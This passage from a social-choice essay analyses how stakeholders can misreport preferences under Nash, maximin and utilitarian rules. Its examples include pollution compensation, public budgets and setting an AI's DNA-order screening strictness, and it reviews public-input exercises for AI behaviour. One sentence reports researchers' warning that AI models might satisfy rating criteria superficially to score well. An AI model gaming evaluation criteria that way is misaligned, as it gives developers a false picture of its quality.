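The two problems have the same arithmetic. In the running example, paying every resident 1 would cost 0.25 per resident more than the plant earns, so residents with no loss would have to give up some of their compensation voluntarily. Such a resident will give up at most L − H, the amount by which an honest claim raises the chance that the plant operates. Under any rule the arbitrator sets, this amount can't exceed 50 percentage points with two residents, 25 with ten, 8 with a hundred or 2.5 with a thousand.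 The limit falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the total that residents give up can grow only roughly in proportion to √n, while the shortfall is 0.25n.

This also explains why the result depends on how costs grow. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) constructs strategy-proof voluntary schemes for public goods whose total cost rises somewhat more slowly than √n. In large groups, these schemes cover the cost on average and come close to full efficiency. Hellwig (2003) had already shown that large numbers help if the cost is fixed, as it may be for a lighthouse however many ships pass it. Pollution is harder because every additional resident is another person to compensate.

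Neeman proposes dividing the right to set production between the plant and the residents. Suppose the plant can choose a level of production K between 0 and 1, earns 0.75√K per resident, and imposes a loss of K on half the residents and none on the others. The efficient level is then about 0.56. The plant may produce up to that level without asking, but any resident may veto more. Residents no longer know whether to overstate or understate their losses, because they would want to have claimed large losses if the settlement raises production and they receive money, but small ones if it lowers production and they have to contribute.

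In a large town with independent losses, the efficient level is also unlikely to be far from 0.56, so residents have little left to negotiate. Neeman proves that a suitable division of rights either makes efficient voluntary bargaining possible or requires only a small amount of coercion. Lawmakers need to know only roughly how large the losses are, because a range of divisions often works.

### When neighbours' losses are related

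Independence of residents' losses is a strong assumption. Pesendorfer gives the example of plants that emit chlorofluorocarbons. After scientists reported that these gases damage the ozone layer, many people changed their opinions of such plants together. When losses are correlated, an arbitrator who has read all the claims knows more about the town than any resident does.

In this example, r is still 0.75, but nobody knows how harmful the plant is. Every resident has the same probability of a high loss, and that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A resident with a high loss takes it as a sign that the plant is harmful. With ten residents, someone with a high loss believes there is an 18 percent chance that all nine others have one too, while someone with no loss puts that chance at 1.8 percent. With a hundred residents, they put the chance that all 99 others have a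 high loss at 2 percent and 0.02 percent, respectively.

Pesendorfer's scheme exploits this difference by paying those who claim a high loss only if everybody claims one. In the ten-person example, each then receives 2.8. A resident with a high loss expects a payment of 0.51, which equals the expected loss from the plant. A resident with no loss would expect only 0.05 from the same claim, so the arbitrator can pay 0.05 instead of 0.91 for an honest report. With a hundred residents, the amount is less than 0.01. The plant can then operate whenever that is efficient, and Pesendorfer proves that this is possible in any sufficiently large town with this kind of correlation. More residents now help the arbitrator, because the probability that everyone else has a high loss falls proportionally faster for a resident with no loss than for one with a high loss.

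The scheme is odd as a practical settlement because whenever the plant operates, the residents it harms receive nothing. They are paid only when all of them claim a high loss, and then the plant stays shut and earns nothing, so the arbitrator must find the money elsewhere. With ten residents, the payments total 28 units, while a working plant would have earned 7.5. With a hundred residents, they total 2,850, and the plant would have earned 75. Pesendorfer rules out fines to keep payments within reason, but in this example the payment to each resident still grows in proportion to n.

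The scheme is also vulnerable to collective lying. If all ten residents claim a high loss whatever their true losses are, each receives 2.8 and there is no plant. None of them would gain by switching to an honest claim of 0, so this is also an equilibrium. Residents of both kinds prefer it to the honest equilibrium. At n = 100, each resident receives 28.5 by lying this way.

The correlation must also take a particular form. If the probability of a high loss is capped below 1, the payments needed for honesty fall as the town grows but don't vanish. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) adds that such schemes tend to break down if the designer is slightly wrong about what residents believe about one another.

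Pesendorfer also considers an arbitrator who can spend only what the plant earns. In a large enough town, the plant can still operate with positive probability, which is better than the result for independent losses. The proof uses a peculiar rule that permits operation in two separate ranges of the share of residents who claim a high loss. In the lower range, where very few do, all the revenue goes to residents who claim no loss. In the upper range, just above r/2, it all goes to those who claim a high loss. Both ranges shrink to nothing as the correlation between losses disappears. Pesendorfer doesn't show that the efficient outcome can be achieved under this tighter budget.

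### Excluding people who don't pay

For some public goods, an organizer can keep out those who don't contribute. A person who claims to value the good little then loses access, however large the group. Dearden's example is a professional group that hires an expensive speaker and decides which members may attend. Exclusion wastes some of the benefit, because admitting one more person may cost nothing, but it can raise money that voluntary contributions to an open event would not.

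*Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) proves that a fixed fee is nearly the best voluntary scheme in a large group. The organizer announces the fee, provides the good if enough people agree to pay, and admits only those who pay. The scheme is strategy-proof, and nobody pays more than the good is worth to them.

Suppose people's values for the good are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the good costs 0.16 per member of the group. At a fee of 0.22, 78 percent of people are willing to pay on average. Enough people agree to cover the cost only 62 percent of the time in a group of ten, but more than 99.9 percent of the time in a group of a thousand. The 22 percent who decline would have received only about 5 percent of the total benefit. If nonpayers could not be excluded, the chance of providing the same good voluntarily would go to zero as the group grew.

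A larger group helps here because it makes the number of buyers more predictable, but it doesn't make every worthwhile project affordable. In this example, no fee can raise more than 0.25 per person, so a good that costs 0.3 per person goes unfunded even though its average value is 0.5. Norman assumes, as Mailath and Postlewaite did, that the total cost grows with the group. Dearden shows that when the cost is fixed, an auction-like scheme approaches full efficiency as the group grows. These results don't apply to the town with the plant, since nobody can keep the smoke away from residents who refuse to settle.

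### Deciding without a veto

When residents' losses are independent, the average loss in a large town is almost certain to be close to 0.5, so the town can be nearly sure whether the plant is worthwhile without asking them. With a hundred residents, a government that allowed the plant without consulting anyone would be wrong less than once in ten million times, while the best voluntary scheme blocks the plant more than 98 percent of the time. Hellwig notes that a fixed decision loses almost nothing in a large group unless some common factor shifts everyone's preferences at once. Asking residents reveals much only when there is such a factor.

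Suppose the government asks residents for their losses, but removes the veto and has the plant pay every resident 0.75 whatever they claim. If the plant operates, residents with no loss gain 0.75 and those with a high loss end up 0.25 worse off. If residents can claim only 0 or 1, honesty is best for both groups because an honest claim already moves the decision as far as possible in the direction they want. If they can name any figure, those with no loss might claim a negative loss, meaning that they benefit from the smoke, to make approval more likely.

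The tax that Green and colleagues studied removes this temptation by charging residents whose reports reverse the decision. The expected total tax is about 0.09 with ten residents and less than 0.00001 with a hundred. It falls this fast because the average resident gains from the plant, so a close decision is extremely unlikely in a large town. Green and colleagues point out that no resident would rather stay out and let the others decide than take part and risk the tax. But a resident with a veto can also stop the plant, and anyone with a high loss prefers that to compensation of 0.75.

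Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a scheme in 1979 that balances the budget exactly. Each resident receives a payment equal to the benefit that their report is expected to bring to the others, and the others finance it. Honesty is then each resident's best choice as long as the others are honest. Hellwig extends the scheme to correlated preferences. Residents would accept the scheme before they knew their own losses, but some would refuse once they did.

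Whether residents agree therefore depends heavily on when they are asked. In a large town where nobody yet knows who will suffer, everyone expects to gain about 0.25 from a flat payment of 0.75 and would sign. *Pollution claim settlements reconsidered* (Goldlücke and Schmitz, 2018) studies a single town that signs a contract before it learns its loss. Even then, if the amount the town can pay the plant is limited, production can be too low when the loss turns out to be small and too high when it turns out to be large.

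A majority vote is the more familiar way to remove the veto, but it can be harsh on the minority in a large group. Dearden reports a result by Mailath and Postlewaite that the minority has to bear a loss equal to the project's cost minus the sum of everyone's lowest possible values. In the plant example, this loss is 0.25n, the entire shortfall that voluntary bargaining could not cover.

When nobody has a veto, removing each person's incentive to lie is almost trivial in a large group. *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) considers a group so large that no single report affects the decision, with equal payments from everyone. A person then gains nothing by lying but also loses nothing, so a lobby may be able to get people to misreport by doing little more than asking them to.

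In one example, a public good costs 4 per person and is worth 0, 3 or 10 to different people. Suppose that 30 percent value it at 10, 40 percent at 3 and 30 percent at 0. The average value is 4.2, so the good is worth providing. But those who value it at 3 must pay 4, so each would be better off by 1 if they could block it by claiming a value of 0. Blocking it takes one such lie among ten people, seven among a hundred and 67 among a thousand. One person's lie soon stops being enough, but the share of this group that has to lie settles at about a sixth. Since they all gain from blocking the good, none of them needs a bribe to join in.

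A tax on reports that reverse the decision doesn't stop groups from misreporting together either. Suppose a project is worth 3 to each of two people and a total of −10 to everyone else. If both claim 20, the project goes ahead. Either claim alone would have been enough, so neither person pays the tax. Green and Laffont (1979) consider two remedies. If the organizer knows which coalitions exist, it can restore honest reporting by treating each one as a single party. Otherwise, it can question a random sample instead of the whole population, which makes cooperation difficult and unlikely. Sampling helps less against a lobby that already reaches a sixth of the people who share its interest, because on average it will also reach a sixth of such people in the sample.

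Bierbrauer and Hellwig prove that a rule that resists such coalitions can only count how many people are for and against the good, and must ignore how strongly they feel. Their result applies to rules that treat everyone alike, work whatever people believe about one another, and never provide less of the good when people value it more. In the example, 70 percent would vote against a good that is worth more than it costs. A threshold of 30 percent would get it built, but would also get it built if only 30 percent of people valued it at 3. The average value would then be 3.9, and the good would not be worth its cost.

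## One rule for AI behaviour chosen by 2, 10 or 1,000 stakeholders

The rules that govern an AI system's behaviour affect many people at once, and they often want different rules. Suppose a company that makes DNA to order uses an AI system to screen the orders. Public health officials want the system to refuse anything that might help somebody make a pathogen, while a research laboratory wants it to fill orders that merely look suspicious. They must agree on a single degree of strictness, with no payments to compensate the losers. If they use the Nash rule, one stakeholder's false claim about its fallback can move the outcome by half the strictness scale, even when there are a thousand stakeholders.

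### Safety specifications and whose preferences they contain

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests DNA screening as one application of its approach to AI safety. It argues that developers of high-stakes AI should provide quantitative guarantees, because tests can miss serious failures. The approach has three components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In the screening example, the specification would set a maximum risk, and the system could fill an order only if the risk was verifiably below that maximum.

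Somebody has to choose that maximum, and Dalrymple and colleagues write that a specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally set by collective deliberation. They also expect explicit specifications to make democratic oversight easier, because regulators and the public can examine and challenge them. But a proof that an AI meets its specification does not protect against stakeholders who lied when the specification was being chosen. If a false report makes the screening more lenient, the verifier will certify the system against the more lenient standard.

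Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research funding agency ARIA. In a 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asked which "social choice mechanisms or quantitative bargaining solutions" could best handle irreconcilable differences between stakeholders' goals and risk tolerances.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme changed course because AI advanced faster than expected. It would now improve its general toolkit instead of building specialized AI systems to use it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, adds that the programme moved £18 million to this work. The original plan also expressed hope for agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers", systems that check its actions against a specification, but Ammann now considers timely international agreement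 on this less likely. The revised plan still seeks bargaining solutions for combining stakeholders' preferences, including when information about those preferences is incomplete.

### How AI developers have combined public input

AI developers have asked the public how their systems should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic collected principles from the public and trained a model on them. Developers have since run other exercises of this kind, and whether those reward exaggeration depends on how the developers combined the answers.

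For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of a series of prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and internal reviewers adopted some of them after considering safety policy and practical constraints. Participants had no fixed formula to exploit. They could still misstate their order of preference, but rankings leave less room for exaggeration than ratings because they don't record how strongly someone prefers one response to another.

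Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* surveyed 503 people in the United States and India, who also deliberated about the issues. Meta, Microsoft and several other companies took part and treated the results as feedback. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported on a second Meta forum, which covered AI wearables such as smart glasses.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) did use a formula that rewards exaggeration. It used data from the same 1,000 people, who had rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and could add their own. In the full version of the dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10.

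Only the participant who added a criterion rated it, so that person's rating becomes its weight. Someone who thinks their criterion deserves a 4 can rate it 10 and multiply its weight by 2.5, however many other people take part. For a shared criterion with 16 raters, the same exaggeration raises the average by only 0.375. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings, so a personal criterion rated 10 could displace a shared one that averages 7. But an AI model merges similar criteria and adjusts their scores before the selection, and people review the result.

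This doesn't show that anybody exaggerated. Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a research and diagnostic tool, so participants had little to gain from exaggerating. They do warn about gaming, but by AI models, which might satisfy the criteria superficially to get a high score. A rater has a stronger motive to exaggerate when a developer trains a model on the ratings.

People also have no incentive to misreport their preferences to a system that ignores them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes an AI system as a social choice function, a procedure that selects an outcome from stakeholders' stated preferences. It adds that many current systems ignore these preferences or provide no way to state them. Developers who increase the influence of public input will therefore give people more reason to misreport.

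### One dissenter among n parties

None of these exercises used the Nash or maximin rule, but a simple model shows what could happen if a developer did. Let p be the share of disputed orders that the AI refuses, from 0 to 1. Of the n parties, all but the laboratory want strict screening and have utility p, while the laboratory has utility 1 − p. If they fail to agree, the company scraps the system and every party gets 0.

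The Nash rule maximizes pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p). A small increase in p raises each strict party's surplus by the proportion 1/p per unit and lowers the laboratory's by 1/(1 − p). The product peaks where the gains and the loss balance:

(n − 1)/p = 1/(1 − p), so p = (n − 1)/n.

The laboratory therefore gets 1/n. If it falsely claims a fallback of b, its reported surplus is 1 − p − b, and the rule chooses

p = (n − 1)(1 − b)/n.

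This raises the laboratory's true utility by b(n − 1)/n. With b = 0.5 and a thousand parties, its utility rises from 0.001 to about 0.50.

Maximin equalizes the smallest surpluses on the two sides, so p = 1/2 for any n. If the laboratory claims a fallback of b, p becomes (1 − b)/2. The laboratory can also multiply all its reported gains by a factor c below 1. Maximin then sets p = c(1 − p), which gives p = c/(1 + c). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule responds to the false fallback as maximin does, but changes of scale don't affect it.

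The utilitarian rule maximizes (n − 1)p + (1 − p), so with three or more honest parties the AI refuses every disputed order. If the laboratory multiplies its reported utility by a factor k greater than n − 1, the AI fills every order. The table shows the laboratory's true utility.

| Rule | Laboratory's report | 2 parties | 10 parties | 1,000 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Honest | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
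| Nash | Fallback of 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Maximin | Honest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Maximin | Fallback of 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Maximin | Gains cut to a tenth | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Utilitarian | Honest | every p ties | 0 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | Scale multiplied by 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | Scale multiplied by 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gain from misreporting a fallback therefore rises with the number of stakeholders under the Nash rule and stays constant under maximin. Under the utilitarian rule, the size of the lie needed to win grows in proportion to the number of stakeholders, so a cap on reported utilities would stop the laboratory from winning in a large group.

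An arbitrator can't detect any of these lies by looking for gains that the parties missed. Every p is efficient, because any change that helps the laboratory hurts the others.

### Nash weights near the fallback

The Nash rule maximizes the product of the parties' surpluses, which is equivalent to maximizing the sum of their logarithms. Near the chosen outcome, it therefore acts like a utilitarian rule that gives each party the weight 1/(uᵢ − dᵢ), where uᵢ is the party's reported utility and dᵢ is its reported fallback. A party that is barely better off than its fallback gets a very large weight.

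When all 1,000 parties are honest, p is 0.999. The 999 strict parties each have a weight of about 1, for a total of 1,000, which balances the laboratory's weight of 1/0.001 = 1,000. If the laboratory claims a fallback of 0.5, p falls to 0.4995 and its reported surplus is 0.0005. Its weight is then 2,000, which balances the strict parties' weights of about 2 each. The laboratory's true surplus at this outcome is about 0.5, which would give it a weight of only about 2.

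The weight has no upper limit, so no number of strict parties can push p above 1 − b. Adding strict parties only brings the outcome closer to the limit the laboratory has claimed. As in the tariff example, the utilitarian rule has the same weakness if no party may end up below its claimed fallback. So in a large group, the lie works mainly by giving the laboratory a veto over half the scale.

The laboratory gains b(n − 1)/n, the same amount a party gains by overstating its fallback by b when parties divide money. In that case the other parties share the loss, but here each of the 999 others loses 0.4995, as much as the laboratory gains, and their combined loss is 499. Any one of them would therefore have good reason to pay for an investigation, even if the rest contributed nothing.

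A strict party gains much less from the same lie. If it claims a fallback of 0.5 while everyone else is honest, its utility rises by 0.25 with two parties, 0.011 with ten and 0.000001 with a thousand. The claim has little effect in the larger groups because the rule already gives the party more than 0.5. No lie can gain it more than 1/n, because p can't exceed 1.

The laboratory can benefit from misreporting even when other parties share its preference. Suppose 100 of the thousand parties prefer lenient screening. Honest reports give p = 0.9. If one lenient party claims a fallback of 0.5, p falls to about 0.50. If a strict party instead claims a fallback of 0.95, p rises to just above 0.95. Under the Nash rule, a fallback claim has a large effect in a big group only if it exceeds what the party would otherwise get.

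Under maximin, strict and lenient parties have equal opportunities to lie, whatever the size of the group. A strict party that reports only a tenth of its gains raises p from 0.5 to 0.91. If the laboratory does the same, p returns to 0.5. In a group of 1,000, the other 998 reports make no difference, because only the smallest reported surplus on each side counts.

Simulations of voting also suggest that the Nash rule is easy to manipulate when everyone shares the outcome. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) compared methods of choosing one candidate with and without a manipulating voter. The Nash rule was so susceptible that the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, often produced a better Nash outcome than the Nash rule itself. This is only indirect evidence about false fallbacks, because the voters submit rankings rather than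 fallbacks.

### Why strategy-proofness in the large cannot separate the rules

Strategy-proofness in the large (SP-L) distinguished the points auction at Wharton from Course Match, but it can't identify the safer rules for shared decisions, because every anonymous rule for a shared decision is SP-L if there are finitely many possible reports and outcomes. This follows from Azevedo and Budish's proof that a rule is SP-L if it is anonymous and free of envy. When everybody receives the same outcome, nobody can prefer someone else's.

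Even an absurd rule can leave each party with almost no expected gain from lying when the group is large. Suppose the AI refuses all disputed orders if an even number of parties ask for strict screening, and fills them all if the number is odd. Any party can reverse the decision by changing its report. But if the others' reports are random and the group is large, the party can't tell whether a lie will help or hurt it.

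The Nash and maximin rules pass for a different reason. SP-L assumes that each of the other parties has some chance of submitting any possible report. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance of submitting a lenient report with a fallback of 0.5, and otherwise wants strict screening. The probability that none of them submits the lenient report is 99 percent with two parties, 91 percent with ten and 0.004 percent with a thousand. Once one of them has submitted it, a second such report changes p very little under the Nash rule and not at all under maximin.

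If extreme reports are rare, the group must be very large before the gain from making one becomes negligible. Suppose each party has a one in ten thousand chance of making an extreme report. In a group of a thousand, a party that makes one has a 90 percent probability of being the only one to do so, and its expected gain under the Nash rule is about 0.45. The gain becomes negligible at around 100,000 parties. SP-L guarantees only that some such number exists, and a designer with a thousand stakeholders may be far below it.

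Extreme reports can also determine the outcome even when each party gains almost nothing from its own. Suppose ten of a thousand parties want lenient screening, and all ten falsely claim a fallback of 0.5. Under the Nash rule, they lower p from 0.99 to 0.495. If one of them became honest, p would rise by only about 0.0005, so each gains almost nothing from its own lie. Under maximin, p wouldn't change if one party became honest, as long as another kept making the same claim.

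*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) criticizes large-market criteria, including SP-L, because they limit the gain from misreporting for each party separately and assume that each will accept a nearly optimal strategy. It proposes a stronger standard for assigning bundles of goods, under which honesty must, with high probability, be the best strategy for all parties at once, whatever the others report.

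*Divide and Confer* (2025) studies a shared decision that depends on information scattered across many people. It uses another test, incentive compatibility in the large. A rule for an infinite population passes if rules for finite groups can come arbitrarily close to its outcomes while keeping honest reporting an equilibrium. Unlike SP-L, this test requires honest reporting to be an equilibrium at each finite size.

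The worst-case gain does distinguish the bargaining rules. By claiming a fallback close to 1, the laboratory can multiply its utility by almost n under the Nash rule and by almost 2 under maximin. The worst-case gain is probably more useful than SP-L for a consultation about AI behaviour, because stakeholders with unusual positions often know that their positions are unusual.

### Fixing the fallbacks

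A designer can stop parties from lying about their fallbacks by setting the fallbacks for them. One way is to announce a default policy that applies if the talks fail, such as refusing half of all disputed orders. But no other refusal rate p would then be better for both the laboratory and the strict parties, so the default would always stand, and the designer would have made the decision alone by choosing it.

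Another approach is to assign every party a utility of 0 at its own worst value of p, and to accept only reports that show risk aversion or risk neutrality. The laboratory's worst value is p = 1. Of the reports it could still make, a straight line from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1 falls by the largest percentage for any small increase in p. That line is its honest report, so misreporting cannot give it more influence, and the Nash rule chooses p = (n − 1)/n.

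A party with a moderate position may still gain by posing as an extreme one. Suppose its utility peaks at 1 when p = 0.6 and falls linearly to 0 at p = 0 and to a third at p = 1. If all the other parties want p as high as possible, the moderate party does best to pose as the laboratory. The lie raises its utility by 0.22 with three parties, 0.17 with ten and 0.002 with a thousand. So once the designer controls the fallbacks, a larger group does reduce the gain, because no single party can pull p below (n − 1)/n.

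Fixing a fallback outcome doesn't make the Nash rule strategy-proof in general. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) considers a lottery for objects in which each person's fallback is an equal chance of getting every object. It proves that people can gain by lying even if they can only report each object's value as 1 or 0. The designer controls the fallback lottery but still has to use the reports to calculate its value to each person.

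The designer could also base the fallbacks on what the parties would do if talks failed. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes a game by Nash in which players choose what they would do if they disagreed, then receive the Nash bargaining outcome based on those choices. This replaces false claims with threats. The laboratory might threaten to build its own DNA synthesizer without screening, which could be worse than a lie if the talks failed.

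Any fallback the designer assigns will also be wrong for some parties. If the laboratory would really get 0.4 without an agreement, it loses by accepting the 0.001 that the Nash rule gives it among a thousand parties, so the designer needs the power to impose the result.

### Capped scales and audits

Limiting every party's reported utility to the range 0 to 1 prevents the laboratory from winning under the utilitarian rule when there are more than two parties. The laboratory can still tell a smaller lie about the shape of its utility function. It can claim to be fully satisfied up to some p just below 1 and to lose everything as p rises from there to 1. The rule then selects that p if the strict parties' combined gain from going further is smaller than the laboratory's claimed loss. With n parties, the laboratory can gain up to 1/(n − 1) from this lie, which is 0.11 for ten parties and 0.001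 for a thousand.

Under maximin, a cap alone doesn't prevent a party from understating its gains. The designer must also require every party to report 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. Even then, the laboratory could report (1 − p)² instead of 1 − p, which would lower p from 0.5 to 0.38 for any n. Accepting only risk-averse or risk-neutral reports would rule out that report. A cap doesn't prevent false fallbacks either, since the claim of 0.5 was already within the permitted range.

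Audits work better against false fallbacks, at least when evidence exists. With a fine worth 1 unit of utility, random audits must cover about 20 percent of claims with two parties, 31 percent with ten and 33 percent with a thousand to deter the laboratory from claiming 0.5 under the Nash rule. A designer can also save effort by checking the most demanding claim on each side first. If that claim is true, most of the others have little effect, and if it is false, the designer can correct it and check the next one.

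A laboratory could document what it would cost to get DNA elsewhere. But many disputes about AI behaviour are about values, and nobody can verify a group's claim that it would rather have no AI system than one that discusses a certain subject.

### Incompatible claims and limited vetoes

When the parties must agree on one shared outcome, two false claims can prevent any agreement, however many parties there are. If the laboratory claims a fallback of 0.5 and one strict party claims 0.6, the laboratory will accept only p ≤ 0.5 and the strict party only p ≥ 0.6. All the parties then get their true fallback of 0. Talks over dividing money break down only if the claims add up to more than the sum available.

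A breakdown becomes more likely as the group grows. Suppose the laboratory claims 0.5 and each strict party independently has a 1 percent chance of claiming 0.6. The probability of a breakdown is 1 percent with two parties, 9 percent with ten and over 99.99 percent with a thousand.

One remedy is to limit how much of the scale each party can veto. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line*, study how a society could decide which options are acceptable, with AI behaviour as one application. Each person reports a utility for every option and a threshold above which options are acceptable. Under one of their rules, the disapproval veto core, a group can block an option if two conditions hold:

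- All its members find the option unacceptable.
- All its members prefer more than a share 1 − s of the available options to it, where s is the group's share of the population.

In the screening example, the laboratory can therefore block only values of p above (n − 1)/n, even if it claims that everything above 0 is unacceptable. This is the top half of the scale with two parties, the top tenth with ten and the top thousandth with a thousand. The strict parties can together block everything below (n − 1)/n. If both sides use their full blocking power, the only remaining value is p = (n − 1)/n, which the Nash rule also chooses when everyone is honest.

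Dong and colleagues cite Hervé Moulin's proof that if a group has more veto power than its share of the population, sometimes no acceptable option is left. A party that can claim any fallback it likes has much more veto power than that, which is why two claims can cause a breakdown. Dong and colleagues most recommend the approval-weighted veto core, a rule that makes a minority's power to block an option depend on how many people approve of it.

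The designer could also ask each party only for its favourite p instead of its utilities. *Nash Welfare and Facility Location* (2023) examines how closely strategy-proof rules of this kind can approximate the largest product of utilities when people along a line each want a facility, such as a library, near them. *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (2021) studies one such rule, Uniform Phantom, which adds n − 1 fictitious reports at 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n to the n real ones and chooses the median.

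In the screening example, the laboratory reports 0 and every other party reports 1. The median is (n − 1)/n, the same as the honest Nash outcome. The laboratory can't lower the median, because its report is already below it, and raising its report could only raise p or leave it unchanged. By the same reasoning, the rule is strategy-proof for any n if each party's utility falls as p moves away from its favourite. The 2021 paper also proves that a family of manipulable rules has the same outcome in equilibrium, which matters for averages on a bounded scale.

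Where money is available, a designer can instead charge parties for their influence. *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (Wagner and Meir, 2023) constructs a strategy-proof rule of this kind for public budgets. Wagner and Meir consider individual payments unreasonable when residents help decide how to spend taxes, but prove that under certain conditions the payments vanish in large populations.

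Neither Uniform Phantom nor the limited veto lets a party with a good fallback demand more than its share of influence. Even if the laboratory really would get 0.4 without an agreement, both rules can leave it with 0.001 among a thousand parties. To protect such a party, a designer has to verify its claim.

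## Dividing a public budget by the Nash product or by maximin

A town that divides money among public projects can give something to every group of residents, so it can compromise more easily than stakeholders who must agree on a single degree of strictness. Suppose each voter ticks the projects they approve of, and a voter's utility is the share of the budget that goes to those projects. Voters can't claim a false fallback or a false scale, because the ballot has no place for either, but they can still lie about which projects they like. Such a lie can at most double a voter's utility under the Nash rule, however many people vote, but the factor can be much larger under maximin and some other fair rules.

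### Efficiency, a positive share and honesty

*Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandt, Brandl and colleagues, 2021) describes an online shop that makes a small donation for each purchase. One customer approves of charities A and B, another of B and C. An efficient rule sends both donations to B, because both customers approve of it. To give everyone a reason to take part, the shop also promises each customer a positive share, meaning that some money goes to a charity they approve of. Brandt and colleagues proved that with at least four projects and six voters, no rule can be strategy-proof, efficient and guarantee everyone a positive share. This holds even if the rule only has to prevent lies that direct the entire budget to projects the liar likes.

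Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) used a computer to find the proof, which goes through 386 sets of ballots. They also give a much shorter proof for five voters, which additionally assumes that the rule treats all voters alike and all projects alike. The first voter approves only A, the second A and C, the third A and D, the fourth B and C, and the fifth A and B. B and C are symmetric, so they get equal amounts. Those amounts can't be zero, because the fourth voter approves of nothing else, so some money goes to C, which the fifth voter doesn't like.

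If the fifth voter instead claims to like B and D, projects C and D become symmetric. If both got some money, the town could move C's money to A and D's to B, which would help the first voter and, according to the ballots, hurt nobody. An efficient rule therefore spends everything on A and B, both of which the fifth voter actually likes. Under the Nash rule, this lie raises that voter's utility from 0.87 to 1.

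The best-known rules each give up one of the three properties. The utilitarian rule spends everything on the project with the most approvals. It is strategy-proof and efficient, but a minority may get nothing. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) study a fairer strategy-proof rule. Each voter controls 1/n of the budget, which goes to whichever of the voter's approved projects has the most support overall. Everybody gets a utility of at least 1/n, but the rule can be inefficient, and the worst-case inefficiency rises with the cube root of n. In their example with a thousand voters, another division would give everyone about 3.5 times as much utility.

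The fairness lost under the utilitarian rule depends on the town. In *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016) examined seven real budget votes with between 200 and 3,000 voters. They compared the projects that got the most votes per dollar to those in a core allocation, where no group could make all its members better off by spending its proportional share of the budget separately. The two methods chose the same projects in almost every case, which surprised them. They note that the results would differ if a large minority wanted very different projects from the majority.

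The Nash and maximin rules keep efficiency and the positive share, so they can't be strategy-proof.

### Free-riding under maximin

If several divisions are equally good for the worst-off voter, the version of maximin used here picks the one that is best for the second-worst-off voter, and so on. Aziz and colleagues show how to manipulate it in an example with seven voters and three projects, say a park, a bridge and a library. Two voters approve only the park, three the park and the bridge, one the bridge and the library, and one only the library. Maximin gives half the budget to the park and half to the library.

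The voter who likes the bridge and the library gets a utility of 1/2 when reporting truthfully. If this voter ticks only the bridge, there are three separate demands, and maximin gives each project a third of the budget, raising the voter's true utility to 2/3. This is free-riding, because the voter stops supporting the library while relying on another voter's ballot to keep it funded.

Adding more park supporters doesn't change this result, because maximin gives the same division whether one person or a thousand submit a particular ballot. The Nash division does depend on how many people submit each ballot. The table shows the free-rider's true utility, as a percentage of the budget, when the example is extended to larger electorates. These keep park-only and park-and-bridge voters in roughly the original proportions and still have only one voter of each other kind.

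| Voters | Maximin, honest | Maximin, lie | Nash, honest | Nash, lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 66.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 66.7 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Under the Nash rule, the lie multiplies the voter's utility by 1.29 with seven voters and by 1.40 with a thousand, but the share of the budget it redirects falls from almost a tenth to a thousandth. Under maximin, the lie redirects a sixth of the budget regardless of the number of voters.

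Aziz and colleagues prove that maximin's incentive ratio grows in proportion to the number of projects m. The ratio can't exceed m, because an equal split among all projects would give every voter at least 1/m, and maximin guarantees every voter at least as much. In their construction with 100 voters and 22 projects, one voter raises their utility from a tenth of the budget to all of it by ticking only one project.

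More voters can eventually remove the incentive to lie. Once every project has a supporter who approves of nothing else, no lie helps, and maximin gives each of the m projects 1/m of the budget, an equal split the town could have made without a vote.

Free-riding also occurs when a group makes several decisions together and tries to satisfy everyone overall. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) gives an example in which three voters agree on the first issue, but each wants a different outcome on the second. Maximin can satisfy only one of them on the second issue. If one voter pretends to oppose the unanimous choice on the first, they appear to have got nothing, so maximin chooses the outcome they want on the second.

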